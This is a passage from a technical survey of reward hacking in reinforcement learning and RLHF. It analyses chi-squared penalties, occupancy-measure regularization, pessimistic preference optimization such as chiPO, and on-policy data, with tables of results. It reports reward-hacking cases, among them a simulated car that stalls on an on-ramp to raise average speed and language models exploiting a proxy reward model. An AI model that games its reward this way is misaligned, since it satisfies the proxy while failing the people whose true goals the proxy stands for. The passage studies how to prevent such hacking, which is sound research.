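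## The chi-squared penalty and proxies that correlate with the true reward

A bound based on KL divergence requires an assumption about the tails of the reward errors, while one based on chi-squared divergence requires only their variance. Laidlaw and colleagues use a chi-squared bound to work out when optimizing an imperfect proxy is guaranteed to improve the true reward.

### A definition based on ordinary behavior

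Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in familiar situations. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

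In their traffic simulation, a car trained to maximize average speed stopped permanently on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway no longer had to let anyone merge, so average speed rose, while the cars stuck on the ramp never finished their commutes. Human drivers almost never do this, so average speed still correlated with the true reward under normal driving.

The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations the reference policy never encounters. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy was so strict that only rescaled copies of the true reward met it. Under the new definition, a policy that improves even slightly on the reference policy's true reward is not reward hacking, however much the proxy overstates the improvement.

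### The lower bound on true improvement

Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and $G$ its gain in true reward. Each is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The main theorem is

$$G \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To prove it, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them $\tilde Z$ (proxy) and $Z$ (true). The difference $\tilde Z - rZ$ has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1-r^2$ under the reference policy, and mean $g - rG$ under the new policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz step from the first section limits the mean under the new policy to $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

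Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward rises by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is $(1-1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so the true reward is not guaranteed to improve.

Multiplying the right-hand side by constants gives a training objective, the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Any policy that scores at least as high on this objective as the reference policy is not hacking the reward. A developer who knew $r$ and could measure the divergence could therefore check whether a trained policy meets this condition and reject it if it doesn't.

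### When the guarantee is positive

The bound is above zero only if

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} > \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The ratio on the left can't exceed 1, because it is the correlation between the proxy reward and the density ratio under the reference policy. It equals 1 only if the density ratio is a linear function of the proxy reward. The ratio must exceed 0.6 at $r=0.8$ and 0.954 at $r=0.3$. If the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the divergence is at least 1 for any policy, and it must be below 2.78 at $r=0.8$ or below 1.10 at $r=0.3$. With that proxy gain and $r=0.3$, the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.15.

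Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

$$G \ \ge\ r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the two examples above, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5 and −0.24 instead of −0.25. The guarantee can be much larger, but it is positive under exactly the same condition.

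Policies trained with a KL penalty soon fail that condition, because the optimal policy weights responses exponentially in the proxy reward rather than linearly. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, the guarantee for such a policy disappears at a KL divergence of 0.89 nats when $r=0.8$, and at 0.09 nats when $r=0.3$. Real training reaches much higher KL divergences. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, PPO's gold reward peaked at 27 nats. Chi-squared is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so a positive guarantee at that point would require a proxy gain of about 440,000 standard deviations, even with $r=0.8$.

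The condition can also be impossible to meet at any distance. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. In these tasks, much of the proxy's variation comes from the starting situation, which the policy cannot change.

Prompts play the same role for language models. The bound can be positive only if differences between responses to the same prompt account for more than $1-r^2$ of the proxy's variance. This condition can fail for reward models fitted to comparisons, because their average reward on each prompt is arbitrary. Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before computing the correlation. This leaves the gains unchanged, since the policy does not choose its prompts.

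### Occupancy measures

In tasks with many steps, an action also affects which situations come next. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compute chi-squared between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time that it spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

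The expected reward is the average of $R(s,a)$ under this distribution, so the proof for single responses carries over unchanged.

Penalizing changes in action probabilities, as RLHF does, is not enough in such tasks. In a construction by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy can move from a good state to a bad one but never return, and the proxy wrongly prefers the bad state. If $\gamma = 0.99$, and the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step and the new policy with probability 2%, the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from 50% to 67%. Yet the action probabilities in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats of KL. With $\gamma=0.999$ and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the harm is about the same, but the KL is ten times smaller.

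They prove that, because of this, any penalty that increases with the average action divergence per step fails, whether the divergence is KL, chi-squared or another in the same family. For any correlation between the proxy and the true reward, there is a task in which some policy raises the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. The sum of the KL divergences over all steps does not vanish in the example, and it bounds the KL divergence between occupancy measures, but it does not bound the chi-squared divergence that the theorem requires.

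For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds of divergence are equal, because the policy does not influence the prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this equality also holds when each token counts as a separate action, but only for KL divergence. They expected the two kinds to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. A developer could still treat an agent's whole interaction as one action, since the environment's probabilities cancel out of the density ratio. The divergence would then usually be much larger, because it would include every difference over the course of the interaction.

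### Can developers check the premises?

Computing the correlation $r$ requires the true reward, which is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. But measuring that error also requires true rewards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor the original has a principled way to choose $r$ without such data. They suggest labeling a sample with true rewards and computing a confidence interval for $r$. With 100 independent labels and a measured correlation of 0.3, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47.

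Rare errors make such estimates too optimistic. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals it except that it overrates one response in 1,000 by 30. The actual correlation is 0.73. As in the two-response case, a sample of 500 would probably contain none of the overrated responses. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the theorem's penalty coefficient would be zero.

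The theorem also requires that the new policy never do anything the reference policy never does. A language model formally meets this requirement because it gives every token some probability, but the divergence can still be very large. In a simulated environment, the requirement can fail. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained in a gridworld spent about 3% of their time on state-action pairs that did not appear in 1,000 sampled runs of the reference policy. If the reference policy actually spent one millionth of its time on those pairs, they alone would add about 900 to chi-squared, and a guarantee at $r=0.8$ would require a proxy gain of 18 standard deviations. If it spent no time on them, no guarantee would be possible.

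The divergence between occupancy measures is impossible to compute exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their discriminator's output with the exact value in one environment, a simulation of a patient receiving insulin, and found a good match.

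Two adjustments that kept training stable weaken the link to the theorem. The first drops the largest and smallest 1% of values when averaging the density ratio. If 0.5% of the policy's actions have a ratio of 10,000, they contribute 50 to chi-squared, and this step removes all of it. The second caps the penalty on any single action, however unfamiliar. In the pandemic environment the cap was 0.1, or 1.25 standard deviations of the proxy reward. Raising or lowering the caps tenfold made little difference to the scores.

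Liu and colleagues report that the original discriminator received too few updates and underfitted. They also prove a bound on its average absolute error in the density ratio. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Chi-squared depends on the square of the ratio, so a small average error does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the divergence.

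### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty with an algorithm they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which runs PPO with the discriminator's penalty subtracted from the proxy reward. Besides traffic control, they used these environments:

- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In glucose monitoring, the policy doses insulin for a diabetic patient. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy measures the cost of treatment.
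- In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing under a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.
- In RLHF, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on the scores of a 70-million-parameter reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model serves as the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method using the penalty coefficient that gave it the best true reward. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

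| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
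| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Training on any of the proxies without a penalty led to severe reward hacking. The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy mattered most in glucose monitoring, where the action penalties gave no improvement over the reference policy and the occupancy penalties achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually made a smaller difference. The gridworld is an exception, although the full results include a score of 7.32 for the KL occupancy penalty at another coefficient, which narrows the gap. In the pandemic environment, penalties on the states alone worked better than those in the table, with scores of −10.24 for KL and −10.68 for chi-squared.

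In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The clearer benefit was consistency. GPT-4o-mini preferred each of the five chi-squared models' answers to the reference policy's between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them had hacked the reward.

The RLHF experiment tests somewhat different penalties from those in the theory, though. It penalizes chi-squared itself rather than its square root. It also adds both penalties directly to the training loss, so the KL term, like GRPO's penalty, has the average gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The chi-squared term gives the same gradient plus half the gradient of chi-squared. The result therefore suggests that adding a chi-squared penalty to a swapped KL penalty helps, but it provides little evidence about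 the KL penalty that RLHF programs normally subtract from the reward.

### Coefficients and bounds in the actual runs

If the theorem explained these gains, the best coefficients should be close to $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For the chi-squared occupancy penalty in the table, the best coefficient was $0.2\sigma$ in traffic, glucose and the gridworld, and $0.02\sigma$ in the pandemic environment. These values match the theorem only if the correlation $r$ was 0.98 in the first three environments and 0.9998 in the pandemic environment. If $r$ were 0.8, the theorem would require $0.6\sigma$, which is 3 times the best coefficient in the first three environments and 30 times the best in the pandemic environment. The researchers found the best coefficients by comparing true rewards, which a developer could not do in practice.

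Larger penalties were safe in most environments but less useful. At $0.5\sigma$, traffic scored −1.38, glucose −50.9 and the gridworld 8.61, all well above the reference policy's scores. The pandemic score was −12.34, slightly below the reference policy's.

At $\lambda = \sigma$, the penalty is large enough for any correlation, and no policy can score higher on the exact objective than the reference policy. Any policy that ties with it has at least as much true reward. Yet the median glucose score at this coefficient was −113.3, below the reference policy's −72.6, even though training started from that policy. Training must therefore have made the exact objective worse, whether because the discriminator misjudged the divergence or because PPO optimized badly. The theorem's bound for the median policy must also have been negative, whatever $r$ was.

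The tables in *Correlated Proxies* do not include $r$ or the divergence of the trained policies, so they do not show whether the bound was ever positive. Laidlaw and colleagues take the gains in true reward as evidence that the bound can often be positive, but a policy can improve even when its bound is negative, because the bound describes the least favorable true reward with the given correlation.

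### Later replications

Liu and colleagues reran ORPO in the same five environments, again choosing its coefficient by the true reward. They also tested a version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator, and their own max-min method, which maximizes the exact worst case above. Their reference policies scored differently from the original ones, so scores can only be compared within the table.

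| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

ORPO improved on the reference policy in four environments, but in the pandemic environment its policy hacked the reward. Better discriminator training stopped the hacking but lowered the scores in traffic and the gridworld. A more accurate estimate of the divergence therefore does not always produce a better policy for a particular true reward.

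ORPO did much worse when Liu and colleagues set its coefficient by the theorem. They tried nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four environments other than RLHF, and ORPO beat the reference policy in only 15 of the 36 settings. In the gridworld it failed at all nine, with scores between 0.1 and 0.8. One of the coefficients tried there was 0.05, which is large enough under the theorem for any correlation of at least 0.1. Laidlaw and colleagues had scored 7.99 with the same coefficient. Liu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on training details the theorem does not cover.

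They also estimated the worst-case true reward of each policy at its assumed correlation. The estimate was negative for ORPO in 34 of the 36 settings, even after they excluded state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. The two positive values, both in traffic, would require proxy gains of at least 12,000 and 231,000 standard deviations, so these values are probably missing a minus sign.

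The max-min policies were trained to maximize the worst case, but their worst cases were negative in all 36 settings. The reference policy scores exactly zero on this scale, so by these estimates, leaving it unchanged would have given a better guarantee than any of the trained policies. Many of them still improved the true reward considerably. In practice, the penalty worked as a heuristic for staying near familiar behavior, and the gains were as large as they were because the true rewards were much more favorable than the worst case.

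A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also prevent real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. They trained a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the proxy, and a policy that optimizes the true reward. They checked whether any penalty coefficient would make the penalized objective rank the true-reward policy above the other two.

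Across ten training runs per gridworld and two ways of turning learned values into a policy, such a coefficient existed in 23 of 80 cases for the square root of chi-squared and in 19 for KL. In the remaining cases, any penalty weak enough to rank the best policy above the reference also ranked the hacking policy above the best one. The test compares only three fixed policies, so ORPO might find a fourth that is safe and better than the reference. Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policies with the penalty.

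## Pessimistic objectives and the coverage of preference data

Developers usually collect preference data once, before training, so if the policy later finds a response that the reward model overrates, no annotator corrects the mistake. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this offline setting with the online one, where optimism works because a learner tries actions that might be good and the results correct its estimates. Offline learners get no such correction, so the theory favors pessimism. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate of a policy's reward where data are scarce, then picks the policy with the highest estimate after this adjustment. However, it may pass over excellent responses that the data barely represent.

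### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$ from the first section measures how well the reference policy's responses represent those of a policy $\pi$. A guarantee requires single-policy coverage if the amount of data needed grows only with the coefficient of the comparator $\pi^*$, and all-policy coverage if it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might return. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early analyses of offline learning typically required all-policy coverage, and work from about 2020 onward relaxed this requirement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with proving in 2021 that a form of single-policy coverage is sufficient and necessary.

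Huang and colleagues use an example to show why greedy learners need more coverage. One prompt has four possible responses, and the learner considers only two reward functions, one of which is true.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $y_1$ | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| $y_3$ | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy. There is a 14% chance that neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ appears in any pair, in which case both reward functions fit the data equally well. If a greedy learner then picks the rival function, it always gives $y_2$ and earns no reward. It could have earned 0.5 with $y_0$, which makes up half of the data and has a coverage coefficient of 2. To avoid this mistake, the greedy learner needs enough data about $y_2$, whose coefficient is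 2,000, even though $y_2$ earns no reward.

A pessimistic learner scores each response by the lower of the two rewards. That score is 0.5 for $y_0$ and zero for every other response, so the learner chooses $y_0$. It misses $y_1$, but no method could have identified $y_1$ from these data.

One objection to single-policy coverage is that nobody knows the optimal policy in advance. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), which deals with games, calls such a premise circular because checking it requires the solution. A guarantee that holds for all comparators at once avoids part of this problem, because the learner then does as well as the best policy that the data cover, whichever that is. Developers still cannot compute how good that policy is.

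Language also makes coverage coefficients large. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that reweighting whole sequences of actions produces errors that can grow exponentially with sequence length. Learners can avoid this when many sequences pass through the same states, because data about a state then serve all of them. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses these shared states in a guarantee for preference data. Text responses share few states, since the state is the prompt plus every token so far. By the last token, the state and action together identify the whole response, so their density ratio is that of the whole response.

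### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into DPO by changing one function. DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta\log w$, where $w$ is the density ratio. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm with

$$\phi(w) = w + \log w,$$

and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(w_{\text{chosen}}) - \beta\phi(w_{\text{rejected}})\big]\Big),$$

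where the clipping keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward.

The new function $\phi$ comes from a different penalty. If a policy maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, then the reward of each response equals $\beta\phi(w)$ plus a constant for the prompt. The chi-squared term makes the objective pessimistic. The KL term only keeps every probability above zero, which the equation requires, and its weight can be arbitrarily small.

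The optimal policy's density ratio is at most $1+R_{\max}/\beta$ under this penalty, compared with $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ under a KL penalty alone. For rewards up to 5 and $\beta=0.5$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The difference matters in the four-response example when both methods select the rival reward function. With $\beta = 0.032$, DPO gives the worthless $y_2$ 99.98% of the time, and the probability of $y_0$ falls from 50% to 0.02%. With the same $\beta$, χPO gives $y_2$ 0.8% of the time and $y_0$ 99.2%.

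The proof starts from the fact that every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the penalized problem in which its own $\beta\phi(w)$ is the reward. Minimizing the χPO loss therefore fits a reward model and optimizes a policy against it in one step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of that reward model on differences between pairs of reference responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the error on the trained policy's responses is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, which can be large. But the penalty subtracts about $\beta C^{\hat\pi}/2$, and for any value of $C^{\hat\pi}$,

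$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} \le \frac{\beta C^{\hat\pi}}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The penalty offsets the part of the error that depends on how well the data cover the trained policy. A KL penalty is too weak to do this because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio.

### The theorem and its premises

The first section gave this guarantee for a well-tuned penalty. Theorem 3.1 in Huang and colleagues holds for any fixed $\beta$ that satisfies the premises, and for all comparators at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

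$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}L}{n}} + \beta C^{\pi^*} + \frac{V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}L}{\beta n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{\lvert\Pi\rvert}{\delta}.$$

The first term is the reward model's error on the comparator. The second is the performance lost to too much pessimism, and the third is the over-optimization that remains when $\beta$ is too small.

The realizability assumption is that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the penalized problem with the true reward. For a language model, this means some setting of the weights would have to reproduce that policy exactly on every prompt.

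The theorem also assumes that the difference in $\beta\phi(w)$ between any two responses is at most $V_{\max}$, for every prompt and every policy in the class. If one policy makes each token of some 500-token response 2% more likely, the density ratio is about 20,000, and with $\beta=0.05$ the implicit reward is about 1,000. Huang and colleagues write that developers can measure and control $V_{\max}$, for instance by clipping. They are more doubtful in their appendix, because enforcing the limit would mean checking all pairs of responses for each policy. They also analyze a version with a separate reward model, whose output is easy to clip. This removes $V_{\max}$ but not the exponential factor.

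The Bradley-Terry premise is essential. Without it, the natural goal is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. Huang and colleagues construct two patterns of preferences in which the reference policy covers such a winner well, with density ratios of at most 2. Yet for every algorithm and any amount of data, some rival beats the trained policy at least 53% of the time on average in at least one of the two patterns. To establish that no rival beats a policy, an algorithm also needs data about the rivals. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee in this setting, but only if the data cover a strong opponent to every policy.

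### Numbers in the bound

The premises allow $V_{\max}$ to be as small as $R_{\max}$. For rewards up to 5, the leading factor $V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$ is then about 110,000. It is about 220,000 at $V_{\max} = 2R_{\max}$, the value Huang and colleagues use for policies derived from a bounded reward model. Under this rate, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 on this scale requires 12 billion comparisons in the first case and 49 billion in the second. These figures optimistically set both $C^{\pi^*}$ and $L$ to 1, and they omit the constant. The proof gives a constant of up to 68, which multiplies the number of comparisons by up to about 4,600.

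The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, annotators choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward difference is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two differences apart. Even if rewards cannot exceed 1, the bound with its constant is $1.65\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}L}$ for the 92,900 pairs in the paper's experiment, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

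The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers don't know. With $C^{\pi^*}=250$, $L=1$ and 92,900 pairs, the theorem's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 1,000 for rewards up to 5 and 0.07 for rewards up to 1. Huang and colleagues prove that a single $\beta$ can achieve the best rate for all comparators, but say it is unclear how to find it from data, because it depends on the true reward and the coverage of the candidate policies. Choosing $\beta$ without accounting for coverage replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ in the bound with $C^{\pi^*}$, so when $C^{\pi^*}=250$, matching the tuned bound takes 250 times as much data.

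### Summarization experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
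| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO's advantage is tolerance of bad settings. The best DPO model is about as good as the best χPO model, but DPO collapses with a small $\beta$, while χPO stays above 50%. Part of this is to be expected, because χPO adds a second penalty and so restrains the policy more at the same $\beta$. Nor is χPO immune to long training, as its drop to 48% shows.

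The tested method also differs from the one in the theorem. Density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used a more general function with two extra parameters, which they tuned for each $\beta$. In five of the six settings, the selected version appears to use the fourth root of the density ratio instead of the ratio. They expect this version to have a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

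### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler pessimistic method supplements DPO with a supervised loss that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's responses. Three groups proposed versions of this method in 2024. It approximates the max-min problem of finding the policy with the highest worst-case value across the reward functions that fit the data.

That problem is hard to solve for a language model, so the practical method reverses the order. It first finds the least favorable reward function, assuming the policy will respond optimally, and then returns the optimal policy for that function. The two orders give the same answer if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class, because a single network of that size may be unable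 to represent the average of two networks' outputs.

In the four-response example, when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are missing from the data, the max-min learner hedges between the two reward functions and mostly gives $y_0$. The reversed method has to commit to one function. The supervised loss doesn't distinguish between them, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally rare under the reference policy and both candidate policies have the same loss. Huang and colleagues let an adversary break the tie, but choosing at random would still be wrong half the time. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, which gives $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ a reward of 0.5 each, the supervised loss would favor it, and the policy would have no reason to prefer $y_2$.

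The method can still work in this example if $\beta$ is chosen well. At $\beta=0.145$, it earns 0.47 even with the wrong reward function. To make it fail for every $\beta$, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which $y_0$ is only slightly better than the other responses and a strong penalty prevents the policy from favoring it enough. With at least a fixed probability, the method then falls short of always giving $y_0$ by at least 1/16 if $\beta$ is small, and by at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$ otherwise. The second bound is 0.0063 for a thousand comparisons and 0.0031 for a million, whereas χPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The difference between the methods therefore matters mainly for large datasets.

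Later methods still use the supervised term. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a length penalty and an estimate of the labeling noise in each comparison. Without those two additions, the objective is DPO plus a supervised loss, so the counterexample applies to it unless the reward class is convex.

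### Pessimism in the reward

Other methods keep the policy's objective unchanged and make the reward more conservative. In reward ensembles, an early version, developers train several reward models and lower a response's score when the models rate it differently, on the assumption that their ratings differ where they are wrong. In the four-response example, five models that broke the tie independently would all overrate $y_2$ only 3% of the time. But if every model learns from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all overrate long answers. Chen and colleagues also object that ensembles take a lot of computation and have no guarantee of how well they generalize.

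In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a single pessimistic reward model. In each step, they sample several responses from a base policy, select the one with the highest score, and lower its score relative to those of responses from a reference policy, while keeping the model's predictions accurate on the preference data. They prove that selecting responses with this model does about as well as selecting with any other reward model, as long as the data cover the policy that the other model produces.

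On the same summarization task, this raised the win rate of selected responses against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data and still performed about as well as DPO and χPO, or better. Their theorem concerns selection among sampled responses, so it does not cover this result. Selecting the best of $N$ responses moves a policy by less than $\log N$ nats, whereas PPO can reach responses that the base policy never produced during the reward model's pessimistic training.

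Too much pessimism can be worse than none. Robust optimization usually maximizes a policy's value under the worst reward function within some distance of the learned one. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in value between the policy and the best policy for the same reward function. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the absolute errors in these rewards add up to at most 1. The policy with the best worst-case value gives the first two responses equal probability, even though the first has a higher learned reward. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

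In the experiment where gold reward peaked at 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, it reached 1.43 for the regret method and only 0.79 for the worst-value method. The theory behind the regret method assumes that the policy can choose its response distribution separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model cannot do this, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. The limit on errors is a bigger problem, because it applies to their sum over all possible responses. An error of 0.001 on each of a million responses adds up to 1,000. The limit also does not depend on which responses annotators have compared, so this kind of caution, unlike χPO's, is not directly tied to coverage.

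### The case for greedy methods and fresh data

Ordinary RLHF and DPO work well in practice without explicit pessimism. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that theorists judge them by too demanding a standard. Standard analyses measure how close the whole trained policy is to the ideal KL-penalized one, while in many applications the reward model only has to rank the best response first. By this measure, the expected loss of a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If the learner also gathers new comparisons from its current policy, its total loss stays bounded however long training continues.

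These results require the true reward to be in the model class and the class to be compact, which roughly means that a finite set of functions can approximate it to any accuracy. They also require every reward function in the class to separate its best response from all others by a fixed margin. The margin requirement is hard to accept for text, because changing one word of the best answer often gives an equally good one.

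Kang's simulation has six possible responses and a true reward with a margin of 0.27. Over the first 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fits the average loss better than decay proportional to $1/n$, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66. Kang notes that the fitted class violates the margin condition because it includes a function that scores all responses equally.

The four-response example meets all of Kang's conditions, yet greedy learning can fail on it. This is consistent with Kang's theorem because the exponential rate depends on how often the data contain the responses that distinguish the two reward functions. When $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have probability 0.0005, Kang's bound becomes informative only after about 15 billion comparisons, though tens of thousands would probably be enough in practice. The bound still depends on coverage through a constant, which is why Jiang and Xie warn against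 treating such factors as constants.

The stronger argument against pessimism is that developers can collect new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO in which each round uses comparisons of the current policy's own responses. If the first round brings the policy closer to the target, its responses represent the target better, and the next round is more informative. For a target error $\epsilon$ in the policy's parameters and a coverage coefficient $C$, offline learning needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\log(R/\epsilon)$ or $R^2/\epsilon^2$, whichever is larger, where $R$ bounds the size of the parameters. With $C=250$, $R=2.8$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, offline learning needs 25,000 comparisons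 and on-policy DPO needs about 830. On-policy DPO also outperformed the offline version in the paper's experiments with language models.

The proof assumes that policies reweight the reference by a linear function of fixed features, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that labels have no systematic error. If an AI annotator supplies the labels, the policy converges to whatever that annotator prefers. The number of comparisons in each batch must also exceed a threshold proportional to $C$, so the method still depends on the reference policy's coverage. For 4,096 features and $C=250$, the theorem's constants put this threshold above ten trillion.

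Below the threshold, fresh data may not help. In the four-response example, DPO with the wrong reward function and $\beta=0.032$ produces $y_2$ so consistently that nearly every new pair would compare $y_2$ with itself. Another 1,000 pairs would have only a 28% chance of including any other response. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features. In their linear setting, this removes the dependence on the reference policy's coverage and needs only two rounds. But the distribution must be computed for every prompt, and annotators must judge responses that neither the reference policy nor the current policy would normally give.

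## The claim that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF

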